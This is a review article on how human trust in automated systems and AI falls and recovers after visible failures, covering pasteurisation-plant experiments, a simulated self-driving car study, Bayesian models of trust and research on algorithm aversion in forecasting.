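# Loss and repair of human trust in AI teammates after a visible failure

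## What trust in a machine is and how its loss is measured

Researchers who study trust in automation ask when people let machines do things for them, and what changes after a machine makes a visible mistake. They first studied autopilots, plant controllers and alarms, and have since added robots, chatbots and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files). Trust usually falls immediately after an error and recovers more slowly. How far it falls, how long it stays low and whether people stop using the machine vary widely between studies. Some of this variation arises because researchers have used "trust" to mean a belief, a feeling, an intention or an act.

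### Trust, reliance and calibration

The dominant definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which calls trust the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a human, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that can follow, such as taking the machine's advice, leaving it switched on or letting it act unchecked. The paper distinguishes the two using a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. A pilot who believes that an autopilot has always held its course might trust it and intend to switch it on, but not rely on it because the pilot doesn't have the few seconds that switching it on takes.

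An older definition, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), describes trust between colleagues as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor that party. This willingness is closer to an intention, the next link in that chain, than to an attitude. Many questionnaires mix the two, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out.

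Researchers can measure how trust in an AI system changes after a failure as long as people treat the system as something they can trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that people do, citing a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They grant that some philosophers may be right that a machine can only be relied on, like a chair, because trust needs a partner capable of goodwill or commitment.

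Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. People can trust a system too much or too little. As an example of too much trust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit.

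The standard terms for how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is switching automation on or off by choice. Misuse is relying on it too much, as happened on the Royal Majesty. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and these often occur because whoever set the alarm did not account for how rare the danger was. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever work remains.

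A fall in trust after a failure can be an improvement. Someone who trusted a mediocre system completely, and trusts it less after watching it fail, now has a more accurate view of its reliability. How finely people adjust their trust also matters. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how closely trust tracks the separate parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for how closely it tracks changes from moment to moment. A user with high functional specificity who catches an assistant in an arithmetic error will check its sums but keep using its translations, while a user with low functional specificity will trust it less for everything.

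### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues also found that three grounds for trust covered most of what earlier writers had proposed: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do that person good, apart from any gain to oneself. Any one of these can be missing while the others are present. A mentor may be skilled and honest but have no special attachment to a junior colleague who is deciding whether to admit a mistake. Predictability alone is not enough for trust, because employees who can predict that their boss will punish anyone who reports bad news will not report it.

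These grounds need some adapting to fit a machine. Lee and See pair ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why people built it). The last pairing is the loosest, because automation has no intentions of its own and can only embody its designers'. Everett and colleagues divide trust more coarsely, into performance trust and moral trust. They include sincerity in moral trust, which was rarely an issue with older automation but is one with chatbots that have a reputation for "lying".

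An error can damage one ground for trust without damaging another. A miscalculation is evidence against an agent's ability, while breaking a rule it could have followed is evidence against its integrity. Researchers on trust repair therefore distinguish competence violations from integrity violations.

### Ratings, bets, advice and the off switch

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiology. Self-report is the most common, and may be a single question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", or a scale with many items. According to Everett and colleagues, one widely used scale contains both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", so its total combines performance and morality. If an error sharply lowers a system's reliability score but leaves its integrity score unchanged, the total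 falls moderately, which does not accurately reflect either score.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) measured trust by the size of the bets participants placed while working with an AI system. The bets shrank after the system had given wrong answers with high confidence. Other experimenters have borrowed the trust game from economics, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to send back. The game is a little odd with an AI as the second player, since an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

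When the task is to estimate a quantity, researchers can measure how far advice moves someone. The participant makes a first estimate A, sees a recommendation R, and gives a second estimate B. The weight of advice is then

(B − A) / (R − A)

A person who guesses 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of a possible 20, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of this type typically find a mean weight of about 0.3, so people favour their own judgement. But someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. If the mean falls to 0.2 after an error, everyone may be relying on the adviser slightly less, or a third of the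 full adoptions may have disappeared. Only the spread of individual responses can show which happened. In the paper's own experiment, 89 people judged the mix of orange and blue in a display over many trials, and real averaging was the most common pattern.

For machines that act, the simplest measure of trust is whether the operator takes back manual control. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) call this "intervention" in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They also measure how often operators hand over a task unprompted (delegation), how often they do so when the system suggests it (compliance), and how long the automation stays engaged. They left out physiological signals because, they argued, arousal tracks stress more closely than trust.

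### Why ratings and behaviour part

These measures often move together, but only loosely. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had correlated people's trust with their use of automation, and found that the average correlation was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, improving it raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same holds when reliability falls, an error will tend to lower trust ratings more than it lowers use.

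In a study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators' trust ratings did not predict how long they kept automation on. Seventeen US Army aviators each flew four simulated trials of about five minutes, doing four tasks at once, with automation available for all of them. They rated their trust on a 12-item checklist after each trial. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others, and the aviators used it about equally at both levels. The task and the workload mattered more. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications, and accepted the system's prompts more often when they felt busy. The sample was small, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, so the study is weak evidence that trust has no effect on use. It better supports the narrower claim that a busy operator's use of a machine can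 depend mainly on things other than trust.

Self-confidence is probably the most important of those other factors. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites earlier work in which operators used automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and took manual control when it did not. If two people both rate their trust in a machine at six out of ten, the one who rates their own skill at eight will switch it off, while the one who rates their own skill at four will leave it running. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew well than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Time pressure, the effort of setting up the system and perceived risk also affect reliance.

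People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues point to people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it, and to others who call AI untrustworthy as a source of moral advice but still shift their judgements toward its advice. So a drop in reported trust after a failure does not show whether anyone stopped using the machine, and continued use is poor evidence that users still think well of it.

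### Two meanings of asymmetric trust loss

Writers on this subject often say that trust loss is asymmetric. They may mean that a single failure lowers trust more than a single success raises it, or that an error lowers trust in a machine more than the same error lowers trust in a person.

Failure may lower trust more than success raises it, and machines may lose more trust than humans after the same failure, but neither claim implies the other. Suppose a failure lowers a machine's rating from 80 to 60, while a success would have raised it by 2 points. If a human colleague's rating changes by the same amounts, failure outweighs success but the machine has suffered no special penalty. To test the first claim, researchers must compare failure and success from the same starting level and account for the limit of the scale, since a rating of 95 out of 100 can fall much further than it can rise.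 To test the second, they need a human comparison and must also account for starting levels. A machine that drops from 90 to 60 has lost twice as much trust as a person who drops from 75 to 60, though both end at the same level.

Good evidence supports the claim that a machine's failures affect trust more than its successes. Lee and See conclude that trust in an automated system tends to depend on its worst behaviour, and note that bad experiences also affect trust between people more than good ones do. The size of the loss varies, however. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that in a recognition task with automated recommendations, a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, so people were judging the machine partly by the result.

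The evidence is mixed on whether people lose trust more sharply in machines than in humans. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which trust fell more steeply after an automation failure than after a human error when people had high expectations, which fits the idea that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. But Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants delegated work in a simulated pasteurisation plant to an automatic controller. Some knew it was automatic, while others thought it was another operator. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when the controller's performance declined.

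### How large a drop would be reasonable

People who call a drop in trust excessive need some idea of what a reasonable drop would be. Probability theory offers one, at least for trust in a machine's ability.

Suppose a user starts with no idea how reliable a system is and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

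(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

| Record so far | Estimated reliability | After one more success | After one failure | Successes needed to make up for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes | 83% | 86% | 71% | 5 |
| 99 successes | 99.01% | 99.02% | 98.04% | 100 |

Because the newcomer's record is short, an error lowers its estimate by 12 percentage points, compared with one point for the veteran. The veteran's single failure still moves the estimate 100 times as far as another success would have, and it takes 100 clean runs to undo. In general, after s successes and no failures, a failure moves the estimate s + 1 times as far as another success would. A sensible observer of a good machine will therefore lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, and will recover that trust slowly. Recovery also requires the observer to keep watching. As Lee and See point out, operators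 can learn little about a machine they no longer use, and a machine that is switched off adds no successes to its record.

The estimate in the table is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that shifts with each success or failure. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) also uses Beta distributions to predict people's trust ratings, but it lets failures and successes have different weights and fits the model to each person. A failure weight well above the success weight would suggest more asymmetry than the arithmetic alone produces.

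A user's prior beliefs can make a reasonable drop in trust much larger. A user might think a system is equally likely to be flawless or to fail 10% of the time. A system of the faulty kind gets through 20 attempts without an error with probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, while a flawless one always does. After 20 successes, the probability that the system is faulty has therefore fallen from 50% to 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11%, and the expected failure rate is a tenth of that, about 1.1%. If the system then fails once, the user knows it is faulty, and the expected failure rate rises to 10%. This ninefold increase involves no reasoning error. Later successes will not lower the expected rate unless the user comes to think that somebody has repaired the system or that a third possibility was left out. Few people would give a colleague even odds of being flawless, which is one reason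 the same error could reasonably reduce trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

Even a small drop in trust can justify a complete change in behaviour. If each success gains the user 1 point and each failure loses 60, using the system is worthwhile only when its reliability is above 60/61, or about 98.4%. The veteran in the table lowered their estimate of its reliability from 99.0% to 98.0%, so switching it off is now the right decision.

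## Operators of a simulated dairy plant and a simulated car

Much of what researchers believe about trust after a failure comes from experiments with a simulated dairy plant. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a computer model of a pasteurisation plant, which heats raw milk to kill bacteria. The operator could control the plant's two pumps and heater by hand or leave any of them to an automatic controller. This let Lee and Moray see how much a fault lowered an operator's trust and whether the operator then switched the controller off.

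### What a faulty pump did to trust

The first experiment, published in 1992, ran for 60 trials over three days, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately to its settings. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that reused the results, lists four fault sizes, in which the pump missed its setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell much further after each fault.

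Trust took time both to fall and to recover. In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a fault continued to affect trust for several trials. Lee and See report that trust declined and then recovered after a passing fault, but under a continuing fault it kept declining until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust can therefore start to recover while the machine is still faulty, provided its user has found a way to get good results from it.

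These operators' trust recovered only partly, and only through the system's performance, since nobody apologised to them or promised them a better pump. Lee and See suggest that operators who had taken over by hand may have missed the evidence that the controller worked again. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

### The trust transfer function

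Lee and Moray summarised the ratings in an equation that they called a trust transfer function. It predicts an operator's trust from their trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and the size of any fault. Raeth and Reising give the fitted version, which with its products multiplied out is

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust from 1 to 10. P is performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 0 for no fault to 4 for the 35% fault. t is the current trial and t−1 is the one before. Each trial lasted about six minutes.

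The first term carries 57% of any earlier rise or fall in trust over to the next trial. The second lowers trust as soon as a fault occurs. The third partly offsets that drop one trial later, so a fault that has ended lowers trust much less than the carryover alone would imply. The last two terms raise trust when output is good and lower it when output is poor, whether or not there has been a fault.

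The table shows how much lower trust would be with the largest fault than without it. These numbers are predictions from the equation, not ratings.

| Trials since the fault began | Fault lasts one trial, output unharmed | Fault lasts one trial and costs 20 points of output | Fault continues, output unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.8 |
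| 3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −3.9 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −4.0 |

Trust drops sharply after a single fault, but most of the loss is recovered by the next trial. A simple tally of successes and failures would justify a much slower recovery, since it would take 26 clean trials to make up for a failure on trial 26. The equation makes more sense if operators treat a fault as a temporary condition of the pump and lower their trust mainly while it lasts.

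A continuing fault eventually lowers trust by about 4.1 points. If the fault also reduces output by 20 points, trust settles another 2.3 points lower, but it regains those 2.3 points if the operator learns to restore the output. This matches the pattern Lee and See describe, in which trust recovers once people can accommodate a fault.

The equation is linear and has no built-in rule that trust falls faster than it rises. When a continuing fault ends, trust rises by the same amounts, trial by trial, as it fell when the fault began. Trust falls a lot in one trial because a fault arrives all at once, whereas another good trial changes little once trust has settled near its usual level. The equation also cannot produce a permanent loss if the fault ends and output returns to normal, so the incomplete recovery in the experiment must have some other cause. The switch to manual control is a good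 candidate.

I would not push the equation far beyond the dairy.

Lee and Moray's equation settles at a trust score of 11.4 on a ten-point scale when output is perfect and nothing breaks, so it only describes the range they tested. Their participants were also inexperienced. Raeth and Reising extended the equation to fighter pilots in combat, using 12-second steps and adding a term for danger, but they concede that no experimental data support their wider scale of fault sizes.

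### When operators take over by hand

Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, credit Lee and Moray's 1994 paper with the rule that operators tend to take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the machine. Lee and Moray also put the rule into a second equation. In simplified symbols it is

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − C(t)] + b B + e(t)

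A is the share of the work the operator gives to the automation, T is trust and C is self-confidence. B is the operator's general leaning for or against automation, and e is random variation. The weights φ, a and b set how much each term matters. Only the difference between T and C counts, so a ten-point fall in trust has the same effect as a ten-point rise in self-confidence.

Suppose an operator rates their trust in a pump controller at 6 out of 10 and their own skill at 5. Because trust is higher, the operator is inclined to use the controller. A fault then cuts trust to 3, and the operator leans towards manual control. A run of good performance raises trust to 4.9, which restores nearly two thirds of what was lost, but the operator still leans towards manual control because trust remains below 5. Trust ratings can therefore recover substantially before the operator goes back to using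 the controller.

Lee's thesis reports that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how operators used the three controllers. The model also fit a further experiment with different faults, where its individual leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation. The fit is good, but past use is one of the predictors, and people who ran a pump by hand on one trial will often do so on the next whatever they think of the controller.

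Operators can also misjudge their own skill. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, students were more self-confident than professional pilots and gave less of the work to automation, which they tended to distrust. Operators who overrate their own skill are more likely to switch to manual control after a fault.

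Trust and use also reinforce each other. Lee and See point out that two operators who start with slightly different levels of trust can end up with very different levels, because one turns the controller on and sees it work while the other never turns it on. Raeth and Reising report a related observation from the researcher Victor Riley. If a pilot can do the job by hand and uses automation mainly to save effort, a failure matters more to the pilot than a recovery, so the pilot shuts the automation off quickly and turns it back on slowly. This asymmetry in behaviour could exist even if trust ratings rose and fell at the same speed.

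### Harmless faults, and a replication

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, also used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study which kinds of fault reduce trust. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Predictability mattered as well as size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always runs 20% slow, but not for one whose speed varies unpredictably.

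Distrust spread between functions of the same component but not to other components. If a pump responded badly to its controls, for instance, operators might also come to doubt its display, but not the heater. In these experiments, trust and use were closely related, and operators did the work by hand when they distrusted the automation.

Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee's thesis reports that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Operators are therefore less likely to notice the faults of a highly trusted machine, and faults they don't notice don't reduce their trust. Lee and See note that trust in such a machine may keep growing even if it occasionally fails.

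More than two decades later, Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated Muir and Moray's tasks with 12 male students, then again with engineering students, and added an experiment on partly automated driving. As in the earlier work, trust lost after a fault recovered when the machine ran without errors. But the occurrence and type of failure had relatively small effects on trust in the plant. Muir and Moray's operators based their trust on faith in the machine at first and on its dependability and predictability later, whereas dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout the newer experiments. A sample of 12 students is too small to establish how large the effect of a fault is, but the replication gives reason to doubt that people who run process plants always lose trust as steeply as they did in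 the 1990s experiments.

### A car that swerved out of its lane

The dairy operators rated their trust every few minutes. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked trust more closely in 40 drivers in a simulator. The car could drive itself on a motorway while the driver watched YouTube on a tablet, but the driver remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes. The experimenters asked eight times in each drive how much the driver trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

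The first drive was sunny and uneventful, and trust averaged 5.72. In the second, the experimenters added heavy rain and slight swerves towards the lane marking, and put half of the driver's payment at risk. Average trust fell by about a third, to 3.77, although the car never left its lane. Drivers took control 3.32 times on average, up from 1.32, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. Their behaviour changed along with their trust ratings, unlike in the aviation study by Ranes and colleagues.

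The real failures came in the third drive, when the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced both swerves in the first ten kilometres of the 33-kilometre route, and the other half after kilometre 21. The first swerve immediately lowered trust by 31% of its previous value in the early group and 35% in the late group. Both groups kept most of their trust, although such a failure could have killed someone on a real road.

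Ebinger and colleagues tested recovery in the 20 drivers who experienced the swerves early. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, the drivers' trust was already rising again. It kept rising over the next two ratings and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. The drivers watched the road more after the failure, then relaxed about as quickly as they had become alert. They returned to watching the video before their trust had fully recovered.

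"Fully recovered" means that the last rating did not differ reliably from the first, which is an easy standard to meet with 20 people. Trust tended to build up over a drive, so drivers who had met no swerve might have ended with higher trust. The experimenters had told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, and everyone knew that the road was simulated. The result shows that good performance alone can repair trust within minutes in these conditions, but not how long an owner would take to trust a car again after it swerved on a real motorway.

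The paper attributes the quick fall and slower recovery of trust to the driver's mental model, meaning their understanding of what the system does and why. A swerve contradicts this model immediately, and trust can only rebuild after the driver has revised it. The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not measure mental models. On this explanation, drivers with more experience of the system should also have understood a late failure better and therefore lost less trust, but their loss was no smaller.

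### Why studies of timing disagreed

Earlier experiments gave opposite results on whether early or late failures do more harm to trust. Late failures did more harm in an experiment that used a questionnaire at the end of the session, while early failures did more harm in one that added up changes in trust during the session. Ebinger and colleagues argue that both results could come from the way the researchers measured trust. People who fill in a questionnaire just after a failure have had no time to recover, so a late failure looks worse. Adding up ratings makes a late failure look less harmful, because the session ends before the failure has had its full effect on the total.

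In an invented example, two people react the same way to a failure, each losing two points and regaining half a point at each later rating.

| Failure | Eight ratings in order | Total | Last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 6 | 43 | 6 |
| Late | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4.5 | 44.5 | 4.5 |

The total of the ratings makes the early failure look worse, and the last rating makes the late one look worse, even though the two reactions are identical. Ebinger and colleagues avoided both errors by comparing the ratings just before and just after the failure. The same problem can arise in studies that vary when an AI image classifier makes its mistakes.

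The experiment found no difference between early and late failures, but reactions varied so widely within each group that this result is uncertain. A standard 95% interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from early failures reducing trust by about 12 percentage points more than late ones to late failures reducing it by about 19 points more than early ones. This rules out a very large effect of timing, but not a moderate one.

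### Does trust fall faster than it builds?

In the recognition task from *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people rated their trust after each of 40 recommendations from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. A single failure moved trust more than a single success did. The loss was marginally larger when the person had already picked the right answer unaided, which fits the importance of self-confidence in the simulated dairy plant.

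It does not follow that losses outweigh gains over time, because successes are usually more common. If a failure costs λ times as much trust as a success earns, and the machine succeeds with probability p, then the ratio of total losses to total gains is

λ(1 − p) / p

With λ at 1.5, gains outweigh losses whenever the machine is right more than 60% of the time. If a failure counts ten times as much as a success, the threshold rises to about 91%.

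Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, explored this with a computer simulation that had no human participants. Simulated workers updated a trust score, by rules that Kalluri chose, as simulated robots succeeded or failed. Kalluri weighted failures 1.5 times as heavily as successes. Total gains in trust still exceeded total losses at every level of reliability, which Kalluri attributes partly to failures being rare. The table lists the simulated ratios beside those from the simple formula.

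| Robot reliability | Losses ÷ gains, simple formula | Losses ÷ gains, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 3.50 | 0.53 |

The rarity of failures explains why trust gains outweighed losses with good robots, but not why they also did so with robots that failed most of the time. Kalluri points to other ways the simulated workers could gain or regain trust, such as messages from the robots. The workers' trust also responded oddly little to what the robots did. In one scenario they began with trust of 70 out of 100 in robots that were 40% reliable, and finished at 73. In another they began at 20 with robots that were 90% reliable, and finished at only 38. Real drivers lost about a third of their trust after one swerve, so the simulation is better evidence for how gains and losses add up than for how people behave.

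The formula also ignores the top of the rating scale, where ratings cannot keep rising after each success. Over any period, total gains minus total losses equals the last rating minus the first. The drivers who experienced the swerves early finished with ratings close to their first, so their gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This was true even though a single swerve caused a large part of the loss and the recovery took several ratings.

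Trust can even rise after errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), 42 people predicted which of six targets an industrial robot arm would move to. For two thirds of them, a display on the robot showed eyes or arrows pointing at the target. Trust fell after an error-free first block, rose after a second block in which the eyes or arrows twice pointed the wrong way, and rose again after an error-free third block.

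The errors probably did not cause the rise, because trust followed the same course in the group whose display had no eyes or arrows to mislead them. Only nine participants noticed the wrong cues, and most of those who had cues said they used them sometimes or never. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that trust rose because people were getting used to how the arm moved. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust over faults that did not affect the plant's output, but they had seen those faults, while most of the people working with the robot arm had not noticed the wrong cues.

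## Forecasters who abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to stake a bonus on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Unlike operators of the simulated dairy plant, who could switch a controller off after a fault and try it again a few minutes later, participants had to commit to their choice. People who had never seen the model forecast tended to choose it. Those who had seen it forecast, and err, mostly chose the human, although the model was more accurate in every study. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a term that now covers choosing a human judge over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

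### Five studies with a bonus at stake

In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how successful each applicant had been, as a percentile among classmates. The experimenters told them that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions, using the same kinds of information about hundreds of past students.

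The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group watched the model forecast the success of 15 applicants and learned the true answer each time. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and also learned the answers. A third group did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten new applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to make one choice for all ten.

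The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters perform, and the experimenters varied the payment rule. In Studies 3a and 3b, 410 and 1,036 online workers instead ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and one that counted. Study 4 returned to the admissions task, but its 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

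The model beat the humans every time. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error in the admissions task and 90–97% more in the airline task.

Two sets of course notes, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, recomputed the choice counts for Studies 1 and 3b from the original data. The table combines these counts with the confidence ratings Dietvorst and colleagues reported, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

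| What people had seen | Study 1: chose the model | Study 1: confidence in model / self | Study 3b: chose the model | Study 3b: confidence in model / self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% (59 of 91) | 3.04 / 2.70 | 54% (145 of 267) | 3.75 / 2.92 |
| Own forecasts | 63% (57 of 90) | 3.17 / 2.47 | 60% (157 of 261) | 3.61 / 2.78 |
| Model's forecasts | 26% (23 of 90) | 2.49 / 2.60 | 44% (111 of 253) | 3.34 / 2.83 |
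| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 2.63 / 2.66 | 42% (106 of 255) | 3.36 / 2.90 |

Seeing the model perform cut the share of people who chose it from 64% to 24% in Study 1 and from 57% to 43% in Study 3b. Seeing their own errors did not detectably change people's choices. The 40-point drop in Study 1 is unusually large. According to *Replication report resources*, another set of course notes, a drop of about 14 points is more typical of the original paper, and the only published replication of Study 3b found an effect of similar size.

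Most people who rejected the model after seeing both it and a human forecast had good evidence that the model was better. Across the five studies, the model made smaller errors on average for 610 of the 741 people who saw both perform. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although the difference in Study 3a could have been due to chance.

These studies did not test the effect of a single failure. Everyone who watched the model saw 10 or 15 forecasts, which missed by about 23 percentiles on average in the admissions task, so participants were reacting to repeated errors. They also made their choice only once, right after the practice round, so the studies cannot show whether the aversion would have faded.

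### More accurate beliefs, worse choices

Much of the loss of confidence was justified. The control group in Study 1 guessed that the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 over ten forecasts at $1 per hit, so its actual hit rate was about 18%. People who had watched only the model estimated 28%, and those who had watched both forecasters estimated 37%. Both estimates were still too high but closer to the actual rate, so by the usual definition, seeing the errors had made trust better calibrated.

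People's choices still got worse, because the better choice for earning the bonus depended on how the model compared with the human forecasts. The human forecasts hit the target only about 14% of the time, and people overrated those too. Those who had watched both forecasters put the model's hit rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet 77% of them bet on themselves.

Study 3b shows the same gap between belief and choice. The control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to get 17 right themselves. The actual figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get only 15 right, and those who had seen only their own forecasts expected to get 8 right themselves. Both expectations were about half those of the control group, so by this measure confidence in the model did not fall proportionally more than people's confidence in themselves. People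 who had watched only the model still thought it would get more states right than they would (15 against 9), but 56% of them chose their own forecast.

Participants answered these questions after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice. That would have made their own forecasts look better, yet they still rated the model higher.

Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. They wanted the model to be clearly better before they would use it. This does not quite fit Lee and Moray's rule from the dairy plant, that operators take over when self-confidence exceeds trust. Lee and Moray's second equation could represent the preference as a general leaning against automation, but seeing the model err seems to have strengthened that leaning as well as lowered confidence in the model.

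Self-confidence still mattered. In Study 2, people were less likely to choose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus than when the payment rules were stricter. Their confidence in the model was about the same in both cases, but their confidence in themselves was higher under the looser rule, at 3.20 against 2.67.

### Forgiving oneself and forgiving a stranger

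Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Study 1 fits this well. Confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 among people who watched only the model, while self-confidence fell from 2.70 to 2.47 among those who saw only their own forecasts. The second drop could be due to chance. The human errors were also larger than the model's.

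In Study 1 the human was the participant, and people may be especially lenient with themselves. Study 4 helps separate this from leniency toward people in general, because the human was a stranger. Confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79 among people who had watched only the stranger, and confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among those who had watched only the model. These drops, 0.32 and 0.44, are similar. However, watching the stranger err did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the stranger, and the stranger's errors were larger than the model's, so people probably are still somewhat more tolerant of human error.

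*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) provides better evidence of a special penalty for automated advisers' errors, because it compared how people used advice from human and automated advisers. It found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the automated adviser significantly more than their use of the human one. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either.

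### Did people expect the machine to be perfect?

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error shocks them. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) studied this with students who looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, helped by an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid reliable. After seeing it err, they distrusted even good aids, unless the experimenters had told them why the aid might err. Knowing why increased their trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

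The control group overestimated the model, guessing that 30 of its 50 rankings would be perfect, but they overestimated themselves by an even larger proportion, guessing that 17 of their own would be. Dietvorst and colleagues also looked at the people in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The effect appeared even in this group, so losing faith in the model's perfection cannot be the whole explanation.

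Dietvorst later developed a different account with Soaham Bharti, summarised by their business school, Chicago Booth. In this account, people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than between a bad one and a slightly worse one, which makes an erratic forecaster attractive.

Suppose the displeasure an error causes equals the square root of its size. A model that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 every time. A human who is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half has a larger average error, 4.5, but causes an average displeasure of only 1.5. Someone with these preferences would choose the human even while knowing that the model was more accurate.

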